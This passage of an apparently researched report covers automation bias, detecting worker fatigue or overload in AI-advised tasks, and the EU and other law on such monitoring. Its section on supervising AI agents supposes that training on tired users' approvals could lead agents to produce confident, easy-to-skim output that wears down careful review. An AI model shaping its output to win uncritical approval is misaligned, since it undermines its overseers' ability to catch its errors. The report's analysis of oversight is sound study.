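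Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, made the stricter comparison. They had 40 students do a tracking task, manage resources and watch for failures of an automated system. For half of the students, a computer switched the tracking task between manual and automatic according to an "engagement index" that it calculated from their EEG every two seconds:

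engagement = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta).

Beta is the strength of a faster rhythm in the brain's electrical activity, and alpha and theta are the strengths of slower ones. A higher score is meant to show that the person is more engaged. The researchers paired each of the other students with a student whose EEG controlled the switches, and gave both the same schedule. The other students' own EEGs had no effect, so the timing of their switches was unrelated to their engagement.

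The two groups did not differ significantly on any measure of performance. But students whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency had a better grasp of the situation when their own EEG controlled the switches. That could be a real benefit for the people who most need it, or a chance result in a small subgroup.

With 20 students in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. Bailey and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which switching by EEG improved tracking, and an experiment with 36 people that used the same kind of pairing reported an improvement. So well-timed switches may sometimes be better than badly timed ones. But these experiments tested switching a joystick task, and a designer who wants to time warnings about drug doses would need to repeat the comparison with those warnings.

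### Delaying advice and adding friction

A system can also prompt users to think before they accept its advice. It might wait before showing a recommendation, ask for the user's own answer first, or require a reason for accepting. But a user who has no time to check the advice also has no time for the extra step, so she may just type "ok" as her reason and end up further behind.

Even a simple delay before users can accept advice is likely to work worst for the busiest people. Suppose that checking the advice takes 30 seconds and the system makes everyone wait 20 seconds before accepting it. Someone with nothing else to do has to wait those 20 seconds anyway, so checking adds only 10 seconds. A pharmacist with a queue can use the 20 seconds to start the next prescription, so checking still takes 30 seconds from her other work, as it would without the delay.

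In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of delaying advice. People in Germany looked at pairs of photographs online and decided whether each pair showed the same man. An AI's prediction was right for 92.5% of the pairs. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the prediction automatically for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest, which they did only 27% of the time. When they didn't ask to see it, they did better on pairs the AI got wrong but worse on pairs it got right. Overall, making people ask had no significant effect on accuracy.

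In the last experiment, 86 people saw the prediction either together with the photographs or only if it contradicted an answer they had already given. They could then change their answer. The researchers conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance, but at the cost of leading people to disregard more correct advice. That describes how people treated the advice they saw. The results for all pairs, including those where the AI stayed silent because it agreed, go the other way:

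| Share of all pairs | Prediction shown with the photographs | Prediction shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched a wrong prediction | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Final answer contradicted a correct prediction | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Final answer correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Wrong predictions made up 7.5% of the pairs. People ended up agreeing with about 28% of them when the prediction was always visible and 38% when it appeared only if it disagreed with their answer. Those who saw a wrong prediction contradict their answer changed their minds only 16% of the time. But in about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, people had already made the same mistake, so they saw no prediction and knew this meant the AI agreed with them.

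The pattern for correct predictions has a similar explanation. When a correct prediction contradicted people's own answer, they rejected it 41% of the time. This is weak evidence of stubbornness, because it covers only the pairs they had already got wrong, and they had got most pairs right without help. The difference in overall accuracy was not significant, and none of the experiments varied workload or tiredness.

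Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment offers better support for matching friction to the user's situation, because having to answer before seeing the advice made a significant difference only under the countdown clock. If this holds up, a system could ask for the user's answer first when a deadline is close, which would require data on the deadline but not on the user's heart rate.

### Postponing the decision or calling someone else

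Postponing a decision helps if it can wait and the user will have more time later. A request to delete old files can usually wait until morning, but a patient with an infection may need the antibiotic tonight. In a department that is busy all day, postponed decisions pile up and add to the overload. They may also pass to a colleague on the next shift who knows less about the case.

A second reviewer could prevent many errors if she checks independently. Suppose that an overloaded user accepts 40% of wrong recommendations and a colleague accepts 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 12% of them. If they tend to accept the same wrong recommendations, the figure could be as high as 30%, and if the colleague signs whatever the first user has approved, it stays at 40%. Overload also tends to affect a whole ward at once. For example, the head nurse whom Brooke Levitt decided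 not to bother was busy too.

### How many errors detection could prevent

In the earlier example, the user was overloaded in 100 of 1,000 sessions, and 80 of the detector's 260 alarms were correct. Each session contained one wrong recommendation, and overload raised the chance that the user accepted it from 30% to 40%.

In the 80 sessions with a correct alarm, users would accept 32 wrong recommendations, 24 of which they would have accepted even without overload. The alarms could therefore prevent at most 8 errors caused by overload, and there would be more than 32 alarms for each error prevented. If the system's response to an alarm worked half the time, it would prevent 4. If overload doubled the acceptance of wrong recommendations from 30% to 60%, the same alarms could prevent up to 24 errors.

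A response could also prevent errors that overload did not cause. The table compares a response that only removes the effect of overload, such as lightening the workload, with one that halves everyone's acceptance of wrong advice, as effective friction might.

| Errors prevented | In the 260 sessions with alarms | In 260 random sessions | In all 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response removes the effect of overload | 8 | 2.6 | 10 |
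| Response halves everyone's acceptance | 43 | 40 | 155 |

Detection matters for the first response, because giving it to random users would mostly waste it, but few errors are at stake. The second response prevents far more errors, and the detector contributes only about 3 of the 43. An organisation that had found such a response would do better to use it for everyone. If that was too burdensome, it could ration the response by how much harm an error would do, which is often easier to judge than how tired the user is.

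### Measures that need no detection

More staff or fewer tasks would reduce overload for everyone, without false alarms. In the example, removing overload entirely would prevent 10 errors, compared with at most 8 for the detector, though hiring people would probably cost more. Limits on working hours are harder to justify as a way to reduce acceptance of wrong advice, because Reichenbach's students accepted less of it after a night awake and Smith's sonar operators showed no clear change. Drowsy driving and slower reactions are better reasons to limit hours.

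Scheduled breaks have an advantage over breaks suggested by a system, because a manager can arrange cover in advance. But the helpline studies that compared nurses' calls before and after breaks measured how cautious the nurses' decisions were, not whether they accepted wrong advice.

Giving people fewer, better-chosen things to check also makes sense. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. The study was about how people experienced the work, and it did not show that those who preferred this approach caught more errors. In Yan's experiment, people who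 set rules about which actions needed approval received fewer requests but blocked less of the agent's overreach.

Known-answer test items are errors that an organisation plants to see whether people catch them. They can also strengthen the incentive to check. If 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong and the organisation plants 4 more errors, the chance that any given recommendation is wrong rises from 1% to about 5%. A reviewer who is answerable for missing planted errors then has about five times as much reason to check. The closest evidence comes from a study by Manzey and colleagues, in which students were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis if they had seen the aid fail once at the start. But planted errors take time to review, reviewers may learn to recognise them, and someone must make sure the missed ones do no harm.

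In Shaw and Nave's experiment, combining pay for correct answers with immediate feedback had a large effect on how often people accepted wrong advice. Employers can offer the pay more easily than the feedback, because they often learn that advice was wrong only weeks later, if at all.

Users could also decide when they want help. They know things that a sensor can't measure, such as whether the next hour will be worse, and nobody has to monitor them. But having to decide adds to their work. In Bailey and colleagues' second experiment, half of the students could press a button to automate the tracking task for ten seconds. Their partners received automation on the same schedule but couldn't change it. The students with the button managed resources worse and reported a higher workload. Those who pressed it most often also did worse at tracking, although they may have pressed it because they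 were struggling. Choosing a setting once, before a shift, should be less of a burden than using a button.

The table lists the closest evidence for each measure.

| Measure | Closest evidence | Was wrong-advice acceptance measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Hours limits | Experiments on sleep loss | Yes, but for sleepiness, not for the limits |
| Scheduled breaks | Helpline calls before and after breaks | No |
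| Scheduled turns at manual control | Parasuraman and colleagues; Jones | No, only missed failures |
| Fewer requests, through rules set by users | Yan | Yes: people let through more harmful actions |
| Known-answer test items | Manzey and colleagues' early failure | Yes: fewer followed a later wrong diagnosis |
| Pay and feedback | Shaw and Nave | Yes: large fall |
| Advice only on request | Kokje and colleagues | Yes: no clear overall change |

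### A proposal for supervising AI agents

Several of these measures appear in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026). They argue that supervising AI agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires, and they want developers to treat the human supervisor's needs as seriously as the agent's capabilities.

The paper's proposals for developers include asking for the user's view before showing the agent's, grouping related actions so the user can review them together, and letting software check whatever doesn't need human judgement. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI and drop targets that reward output alone. The person who approves an action should not benefit from its approval. The paper draws these proposals from earlier research and does not test them.

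The paper also recommends looking for signs of poor supervision, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. If someone misses planted errors, the employer could respond with a break, a different task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may game the measures. For example, a reviewer judged on how long she spends could leave the window open while doing something else.

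Uncritical approvals could also do harm beyond the individual error, because developers may treat them as evidence that an agent did well and use them to train it. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training could lead agents to produce more of it, making careful review even harder. The paper presents this as a possibility and does not show that it has happened.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The tasks do differ, but the evidence that people are getting worse at supervision is weaker, since it includes users' own reports and a study of brain connectivity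 during essay writing, neither of which measures missed errors. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt its coding agent more often, which gives the objection some support, though those interruptions may not have caught anything harmful.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they reply that users rarely study explanations closely, that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that no interface removes the strain of a long session. Kokje and colleagues' second experiment fits this reply. It gave 77 people the AI's similarity rating for two faces as a percentage, either automatically or on request, and neither version reduced errors overall. But a percentage alone explains very little. Better information should help more when a prompt gives almost no information, as with a request to run an unfamiliar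 file.

The last objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that they no longer need close supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that laws already require human oversight, and that training on users' approval can't be the solution if the approval is careless. But the objection has some force even if agents remain imperfect, because more reliable agents could cause less harm even if people supervise them worse, as the 1993 gauge experiment suggested for automation. This depends on users not also trusting them with more dangerous work. If an agent makes a tenth as many errors but each does twenty times as much harm, the expected harm doubles, even if its supervisor catches the same share of them.

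## What such monitoring reveals, and what the law allows

Timing a pharmacist's keystrokes to detect overload also produces evidence about who she is, how well her hands work and whether she is copying someone else's text. European law restricts some uses of this evidence and allows others, often depending on the type of signal rather than how much it reveals.

### What typing and fatigue records give away

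Typing rhythm can identify a person. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) cites an experiment by Killourhy and Maxion that verified the identities of 51 people from their typing with an equal-error rate of 9.6%, meaning the system could reject 9.6% of genuine users while accepting 9.6% of impostors. That is too inaccurate to replace a password, but similar accuracy on ordinary text would often be enough to tell which of two colleagues had used a shared computer.

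Typing also shows whether someone is composing or copying. People who compose pause longer before difficult words, while people who copy keep a steadier pace. Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, used a classifier based on such differences to distinguish real essay writing from several kinds of faked or copied typing by 4,971 writers. It would rank a randomly chosen genuine sample above a fake one about 83% of the time. An employer who collected keystrokes to detect overload could also use them to look for staff who retype a chatbot's answers.

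Condrey proposes to protect people's identities by rounding each interval between keystrokes down to the nearest 5 milliseconds, so that 118 milliseconds becomes 115. This is meant to remove the tiny timing differences that identify people while keeping the pauses of a second or more that indicate mental effort. But in research that Condrey cites, a much coarser clock of 15 milliseconds raised the error rate in identifying people by only 4.2%. Rounding to 5 milliseconds would therefore probably leave most of the identifying information intact. Condrey projected the privacy gain rather than measuring it.

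Keystrokes may also contain signs of disease. In 2016 the neuroQWERTY project reported that the time people held down each key could help distinguish 42 people with early Parkinson's disease from 43 without it. A randomly chosen patient scored higher than a randomly chosen healthy person about 81% of the time. Such a test would be poor for screening employees. Suppose 2 of 1,000 employees have early Parkinson's, and a test detects 75% of cases and correctly clears 75% of healthy people. It would flag one or two people with the disease and about 250 without it, whom an employer might then treat as ill.

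Age, anxiety, motor impairments, screen reader use and writing in a second language also affect typing. Each makes overload harder to detect, and the typing data might reveal any of them.

A fatigue record reveals more as it gets longer. One drowsy morning means little, but drowsiness every weekday since March could point to a new baby, a sick parent, a second job, a sleep disorder or a medicine that makes people sleepy. If the drowsiness returns after each monthly hospital appointment, a manager might guess that the employee is having treatment.

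### From the keyboard to the manager

Usually, the pharmacist's computer records when she presses each key, software calculates features such as her average pause, and a model converts them into an overload score. The system may then store the score with her name and the time, and a dashboard may show it to her manager.

A fatigue score calculated from a hospital worker's keystrokes no longer contains the small timing differences that could identify her or suggest a tremor. But a log of scores shows when she tends to be tired, and her manager can compare it with her rota and sick leave. Deleting the keystrokes immediately would therefore reduce the risk but not remove the part that comes from the log. Function creep is easiest once the log exists, because the same scores could influence a promotion or help the hospital blame her for a drug error.

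### Fatigue, stress and overload under the EU ban

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban, in Article 5(1)(f), has applied since 2 February 2025 (Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, *Prohibited practices*). The European Commission published guidelines on it that month. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

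A system that detects fatigue does not need the safety exception because it does not infer an emotion. Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives happiness, anger and shame as examples of emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports the guidelines' example of a system that detects a pilot's or driver's fatigue and suggests a break.

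Stress is harder to classify. Recital 18 does not mention it, but the recital's list is not exhaustive. According to CDT's *EU AI Act Explainer Pt 4* (2025), the guidelines do not allow employers to use the medical exception to monitor stress levels. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) likewise concludes that detecting burnout at work remains prohibited. Stress monitoring would need an exception only if the ban covered it, so the Commission seems to regard at least some stress detection as inferring emotion.

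The Act does not settle whether overload counts as an emotion. Mental workload is a relation between a task's demands and a person's capacity, which is a good reason to distinguish it from an emotion. But designers often train detectors on people's reports of how they felt. The NASA Task Load Index includes a frustration rating, so a model that predicts the total score is partly predicting a feeling. Renaming a stress score "overload" may not exempt it from the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines interpret emotion broadly, partly to stop companies from avoiding the ban by changing their terminology. Predicting missed tasks would be legally safer than predicting how people feel.

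### Are typing data biometric?

The Commission reads the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data. The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The definition in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification.

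The guidelines use the AI Act's broader definition. The law firm Freshfields lists keystroke patterns as an example of biometric data, and HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban covers inferring emotions from keystrokes. But Recital 14 of the Act requires "biometric data" to be interpreted in light of the GDPR's definition, and the Future of Privacy Forum argues that the Commission appears to have disregarded this requirement.

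The narrower reading would leave out typing data that cannot identify the user. *Biometrics* (2022), from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, acknowledges a similar gap, noting that keystroke analysis used to classify people may fall outside the legal definition. Under the narrower reading, a company could try to escape the ban by blurring the keystroke times enough to hide who was typing, while still inferring stress from the longer pauses. The broader reading fits the purpose of the ban better, since the employer already knows who the worker is.

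Under both readings, the ban does not cover inferring emotions from the wording of a message. *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* proposes a chatbot that scores both the wording of messages and the time users take to reply. The ban would not cover scoring the wording, but it might cover scoring the reply times.

| System an employer might use | Does the emotion ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Detects drowsiness from a driver's eyelids | No, because fatigue is not an emotion |
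| Infers stress from typing rhythm | Probably, on the Commission's reading |
| Infers stress from the words in messages | No, on the Commission's reading, but other laws may forbid it |
| Infers overload from heart rate | Unclear, because overload may not be an emotion |
| Counts the orders waiting for a pharmacist | No, because it uses neither emotions nor biometric data |

The safety exception is narrow. CDT reports that employers must have an explicit need, do only what is strictly necessary and provide safeguards. The exception covers threats to life and health but not to property, so an accounting firm could not use it to prevent expensive mistakes. A hospital could argue that detecting nurses' stress protects patients from wrong doses, but the experiments on help timed by brain activity would do little to support that argument.

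### Automation bias in the oversight rules

A system that the ban doesn't cover may still be "high-risk" under the AI Act. This category includes emotion recognition outside work and education, and AI that employers use to monitor workers' performance and behaviour or to allocate tasks according to individual behaviour. A fatigue detector that gives tired staff fewer cases could fall into it. The European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation this year.

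Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which it calls automation bias. It does not require anyone to measure whether those people are tired or overloaded. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since many of the students in a study by Manzey and colleagues followed a wrong diagnosis despite being warned. A provider who wants to do more could make the evidence easier to check.

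These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives revised dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation did not roll back anything already in force, so it did not delay the ban on inferring emotions.

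### Health data, necessity and consent

The GDPR applies whether or not a system uses AI or infers an emotion. It gives extra protection to data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. Employers may process such data only on a few grounds, such as meeting a legal duty or providing occupational medicine. A single drowsiness score may not count as health data, but a record that suggests a sleep disorder probably would. The Court of Justice held in 2022 (case C-184/20) that data can receive the extra protection even when they reveal sensitive information only indirectly.

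Employers who rely on their "legitimate interests" must also show that the processing is necessary and that the worker's interests don't outweigh theirs. Necessity depends partly on whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the same aim, which is close to the fourth premise of the argument for state detection. A hospital that had never tried reducing the number of alerts would find it hard to show that it needed to monitor nurses' heart rates.

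Employers can seldom rely on consent to justify such monitoring. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers this unlikely when an employer asks a worker for it. A nurse may agree to wear a sensor because she fears what her manager will think if she refuses.

Regulators had restricted emotion detection at work before the AI Act. In 2022 the Hungarian authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority required a separate assessment of the employees' interests because of their subordinate position. The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data. A company could therefore still lose a case over monitoring employees' typing even if it showed that typing data are not biometric.

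### A stress detector that only the worker can see

The most relevant recent decision is *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026) by Garante Privacy, the Italian regulator. It concerns a plug-in from the Italian company Myndoor that uses AI to estimate workers' stress from the wording of their Slack and Teams messages. Employers pay for the plug-in, but each worker decides whether to switch it on. The regulator accepted this part of the design, comparing the plug-in to counselling or health insurance that an employer pays for without learning who used it or why.

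Employers could also request a weekly report on the workforce's overall stress, available only if at least ten workers had activated the plug-in. Only one company had received one. When its number of users fell, the system stopped producing reports and blocked access to the old ones. The regulator found no proven breach, since that company could not identify anyone from the report. But it warned Myndoor that sending these reports was likely to break the law, because the regulator could not rule out that another employer would be able to identify workers. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* notes that the regulator did not fine Myndoor.

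A minimum of ten may be too weak. Suppose 11 workers have an average stress score of 4.0. One goes on leave, and the other 10 average 3.7 the next week. The totals are 44 and 37, so if nobody else's score changed, the absent worker's score was 7. Real scores would change, which makes the estimate less certain, but a manager could repeat the comparison over several weeks. If the average is high enough, a manager can tell that nearly everyone is stressed without comparing weeks.

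The regulator relied heavily on an Italian rule that bars employers from collecting information irrelevant to a person's work. It held that the rule covers a worker's emotional state, including stress. It also cited the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, although Myndoor analyses text, which the Commission's guidelines exclude from that ban. The Italian rule applies whatever type of data is analysed, so the warning could stand without the AI Act. The regulator did not assess whether Myndoor's stress estimates were scientifically reliable.

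### Amazon's scanners

Measuring what workers do can be easier to justify than inferring how they feel, but it can still lead to a fine. In December 2023 the French regulator, CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million. According to Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024), CNIL objected to measures of how long workers' scanners were inactive and how fast workers scanned items. It also objected to how long the company kept the data.

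France's highest administrative court disagreed with much of this on 23 December 2025 and cut the fine to €15 million, as PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports. The court accepted three indicators:

- One flagged two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart while a worker was storing items.
- Another recorded scanner inactivity of more than ten minutes.
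- The other covered scanner activity just before and after breaks.

But the court agreed that Amazon had not justified keeping every indicator for 31 days.

The 1.25-second indicator resembles a log of recommendations that users accept too quickly to have checked. The court accepted that Amazon used the indicator to find handling errors, not to make people work faster. A hospital could make a similar case for flagging high-risk prescriptions approved within a second, provided it did not turn the flags into a speed target. The ruling doesn't guarantee that such a log would be lawful, since the indicator applied to only one type of warehouse task. The hospital would also have to justify how long it kept each flag.

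### Delivery riders and other platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, is stricter. It covers people who get work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers. Under Article 7, platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or to infer a worker's state of health from personal data.

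These rules apply whether or not the data are biometric, so inferring stress from a rider's messages would be as unlawful as inferring it from their voice. It is less clear whether the rules cover fatigue, which the AI Act excludes from "emotion" but a court might consider a psychological state or a sign of ill health. A delivery company with a drowsiness detector would therefore need a different legal analysis from a haulage firm that employs its drivers directly. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

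### Biometric and neural data in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so what employers may monitor depends heavily on the state. Illinois requires companies to obtain a written release before they collect fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of the eye, hand or face geometry, and lets people sue companies that don't. The Illinois law does not list typing rhythm, but it could cover a camera that maps a driver's face to detect drowsiness. Employers there may require workers to sign the release as a condition of the job, whereas the GDPR would not normally treat such consent as freely given.

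California's privacy law counts keystroke patterns and sleep data as biometric information if they contain identifying information. It covers employees of the larger businesses it applies to. It mainly gives them rights to learn about their data, have it deleted and limit certain uses of it, rather than banning monitoring.

Wearable devices that record brain activity could reveal a worker's concentration and emotional responses. *The challenge of wearable neurodevices for workplace monitoring* (2024) describes their use at work as an emerging practice. California and Colorado passed laws on neural data in 2024. California protects information measured from a person's nervous system but not information inferred from other sources, so its law would cover an EEG recording but not an overload score calculated from typing, even if both led to the same conclusion about the user. Colorado's neural-data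 law covers only data that someone uses or intends to use for identification, and the state's main privacy act generally excludes people acting as employees. An employer's EEG workload monitor could fall outside Colorado's neural-data law on both grounds.

### China's rules on human-like AI

In December 2025, Chinese regulators published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The draft would have required providers to recognise users' states, assess their emotions and dependence on the service, and intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. Providers would also have had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, which requires only timing the session.

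The rules took effect in July 2026, but the draft is not reliable evidence of what they now require, so any claim that they impose a duty to assess emotions needs checking against the final Chinese text. The draft aimed to protect people from emotional harm and dependence, which is not the purpose of an advice system, and a user can depend on a chatbot without being tired or overloaded. Even so, the draft would have required providers to infer emotions, which EU employers generally may not do.

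### Keeping the data in a closed loop

EU vehicle rules offer a way to detect fatigue without keeping a record of it. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires new vehicles to have drowsiness warnings. Under Article 6(3), these systems must not continuously record or keep any data beyond what they need within a "closed-loop system". They must delete the data immediately after processing and never make them available to third parties.

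A pharmacy computer could similarly calculate a score on the device, show a warning, and delete both the keystrokes and the score. The pharmacist's employer would never have her data, so it would not need to promise to use them responsibly.

The design works best when the only response is a private warning. If the computer sends prescriptions to a colleague whenever the pharmacist seems tired, the colleague will notice. The record of reassigned prescriptions would also show when the pharmacist seemed tired, even if the system had deleted every score. The system could avoid this problem by giving everyone the same extra step, or by choosing cases according to the harm an error would do.

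A closed loop deletes its data, so nobody can use the data to find out whether the warnings work, though researchers could test the system separately with volunteers. The loop also rules out telling a manager, which Seeing Machines reported as helpful in its study of truck drivers. An employer who wants that benefit needs a design that reveals much more. The table shows who would learn what under four designs.

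| Design | The user learns | The supplier learns | The employer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device warning, with immediate deletion | That they seem tired or overloaded now | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone sees the warning or its effects |
| User-only record | Their own pattern over time | Individual scores, if it stores the record on its servers | Nothing, unless the user shares the record or someone gains access to it |
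| Team aggregate | The team's result, if the employer shares it | Usually the individual scores behind the result | The team's overall state, and sometimes an individual's by subtraction |
| Individual report to the employer | Their own result, if the employer shares it or they request it | Individual scores, if it runs the service | Each person's state, and over time possible signs of illness, medication or caring duties |

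## The ethical case for and against detection

The law allows some kinds of state detection, such as drowsiness warnings that keep no data. Whether a company or a hospital should use them is a separate question. The argument for using them starts from what the provider of an advice system can foresee.

### What providers owe

Suppose a company sells hospital software that recommends doses, and a pharmacist has to approve each one. The company knows that some recommendations are wrong and that an overworked pharmacist may miss the errors. It also influences how many requests she gets and how easy they are to check. Philosophy News describes the business ethicist Daryl Koehn's view that businesses are responsible for consequences a reasonable person could anticipate, and lists over-reliance among the well-documented harms of AI. On this view, the company owes care to the pharmacist, who may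 have to live with a fatal mistake, and to the patient, who can't check the dose.

Human approval is supposed to protect patients. But if a pharmacist has to approve 300 prescriptions in an eight-hour shift and a proper check takes two minutes, checking them all would take ten hours. A hospital that tells patients a pharmacist reviews every dose is then claiming a protection they don't have. An organisation that relies on human approval should therefore find out whether its reviewers are able to check properly.

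Detection could also help the pharmacist avoid harming anyone, which she already wants, because she may not notice that her judgement is getting worse. In Smith and colleagues' study, sonar operators became more confident in their false alarms after a night awake, so tired people may not always know when to doubt themselves. A private warning would give her information about her state and leave the decision to her.

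These arguments support a duty to take care, which is not the same as a duty to detect anyone's state. The hospital needs only a clock and the number of prescriptions to work out that 300 proper checks won't fit into a shift. The evidence also affects what a provider can foresee. A provider can reasonably expect people with several tasks to miss more automation failures, but it is much less clear that sleepy people accept more wrong advice.

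### How far driving is a guide

Drowsiness warnings in cars seem easy to justify. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who closes her eyes for three seconds travels about 83 metres without seeing the road. Nobody can check her steering before it takes effect, and the people she might hit have not agreed to the risk. She can usually find somewhere to stop, and a false alarm does her little harm.

A pharmacist's mistake usually takes longer to do harm than a driver's. Someone still has to prepare the dose and give it to the patient, which leaves time for less intrusive protections, such as a second check of the most dangerous drugs. But in some office work, a mistake can do harm as quickly as it does in driving. An AI agent can delete a company's records within a second of someone approving the command.

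Drowsiness is also better defined than overload and more closely tied to the danger. A driver who falls asleep can't steer, whereas an overloaded pharmacist may still check the doses that matter most. The comparison with driving is strongest when the system warns only the person it monitors. A camera that reports a truck driver's drowsiness to his manager detects the same state as one that alerts only him, but raises further questions about pressure, stress and blame.

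### Selling to people when they are tired

A company that can tell when someone is too tired to check advice may also be able to tell when she is too tired to resist a sales pitch. In *Digital Market Manipulation*, Calo (2014) built on a 1999 theory that companies exploit consumers' predictable mistakes, for instance by charging $9.99 because it seems closer to $9 than to $10. Calo argued that personal data allow companies to find the moments when each person is weakest. A company could count the decisions someone makes on her phone and target her when she is "most depleted". A doughnut shop could text a person who is trying not to snack when he is least likely to resist.

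Calo based these examples on the idea that willpower runs out with use, for which the 23-laboratory test in 2016 found almost no support. But a company doesn't need a correct theory of willpower, because it can send offers at different times and see when people buy. It can also profit from an effect that might be too small to justify a safety system's false alarms. If better timing raised the share of people who buy from 2.0% to 2.2%, 10 million messages would bring 20,000 extra sales. Removing names from the data would not prevent this because, as Calo points out, the company only needs to know that it is dealing with the same person.

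In 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* obtained a Facebook document about young users' emotions. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the 23-page document described how advertisers could reach users as young as 14 when they needed "a confidence boost". The Conversation reported that the analysis covered 6.4 million young people and claimed to identify when they felt "stressed" or "overwhelmed", among other states.

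In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook denied offering tools to target people by their emotional state. It said the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used it to target advertisements. It also admitted the research had not gone through the company's usual review process.

Grassley (2025), then chairman of the US Senate's judiciary committee, wrote to Facebook's parent company, Meta, that the denial appeared misleading. He cited internal messages in which an executive asked if it was true that Facebook couldn't confirm that it didn't target people by insecurity or mood. A colleague replied that this was correct, "unfortunately". Grassley also passed on an allegation by the whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams that advertisers targeted teenage girls with beauty products after the girls took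 down a selfie.

The messages suggest that Facebook's staff could not rule out the practice, though this does not prove that it happened. But even by Facebook's account, a researcher analysed young people's emotions for marketers and bypassed the review that should have caught any problems. An internal procedure is therefore not enough to guarantee that overload data will be used only for safety.

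Defenders of detection can reply that the same data may help or harm people, depending on how a company uses them. Calo concedes that a customer suffers no "objective" privacy harm if the use benefits him, as when a hotel chain remembers that he needs a hypoallergenic pillow. He proposes research ethics boards for companies and paid versions of services that offer more privacy, which would reduce the incentive to exploit users. Vladeck (2014) found Calo's argument persuasive but thought he might have underestimated what regulators could already do about the worst abuses. A warning that never leaves the user's device would avoid most of the danger. The objection to detection is much stronger when a company keeps the readings and earns more if people buy or stay online.

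### Refusing to be monitored

European rules on consent recognise that an employee may feel unable to refuse monitoring. Even a voluntary scheme can put pressure on her. If nine out of ten pharmacists share their fatigue scores, the manager may assume that the tenth has something to hide.

Consent is not always necessary, however. Airlines can require pilots to take alcohol tests because passengers can't protect themselves from a drunk pilot. But alcohol clearly impairs flying and a test can measure it fairly accurately, whereas an overload score based on typing has neither advantage.

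Workers can also negotiate as a group. Bowdler (2025) reports that collective representation has been effective in limiting how employers use algorithms to control work. A union could insist that warnings stay private and that workers can switch them off without their manager knowing. This would give workers more influence than a consent form does, though it wouldn't give every worker a free choice.

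### Does monitoring cause stress?

Monitoring people for overload could itself add to their strain. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined the results of 70 samples. The table shows how strongly monitoring correlated with several outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
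|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, all studies | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Stress, workplace studies | 21 | 0.16 | 0.10 to 0.23 |
| Stress, laboratory studies | 13 | 0.00 | −0.11 to 0.10 |
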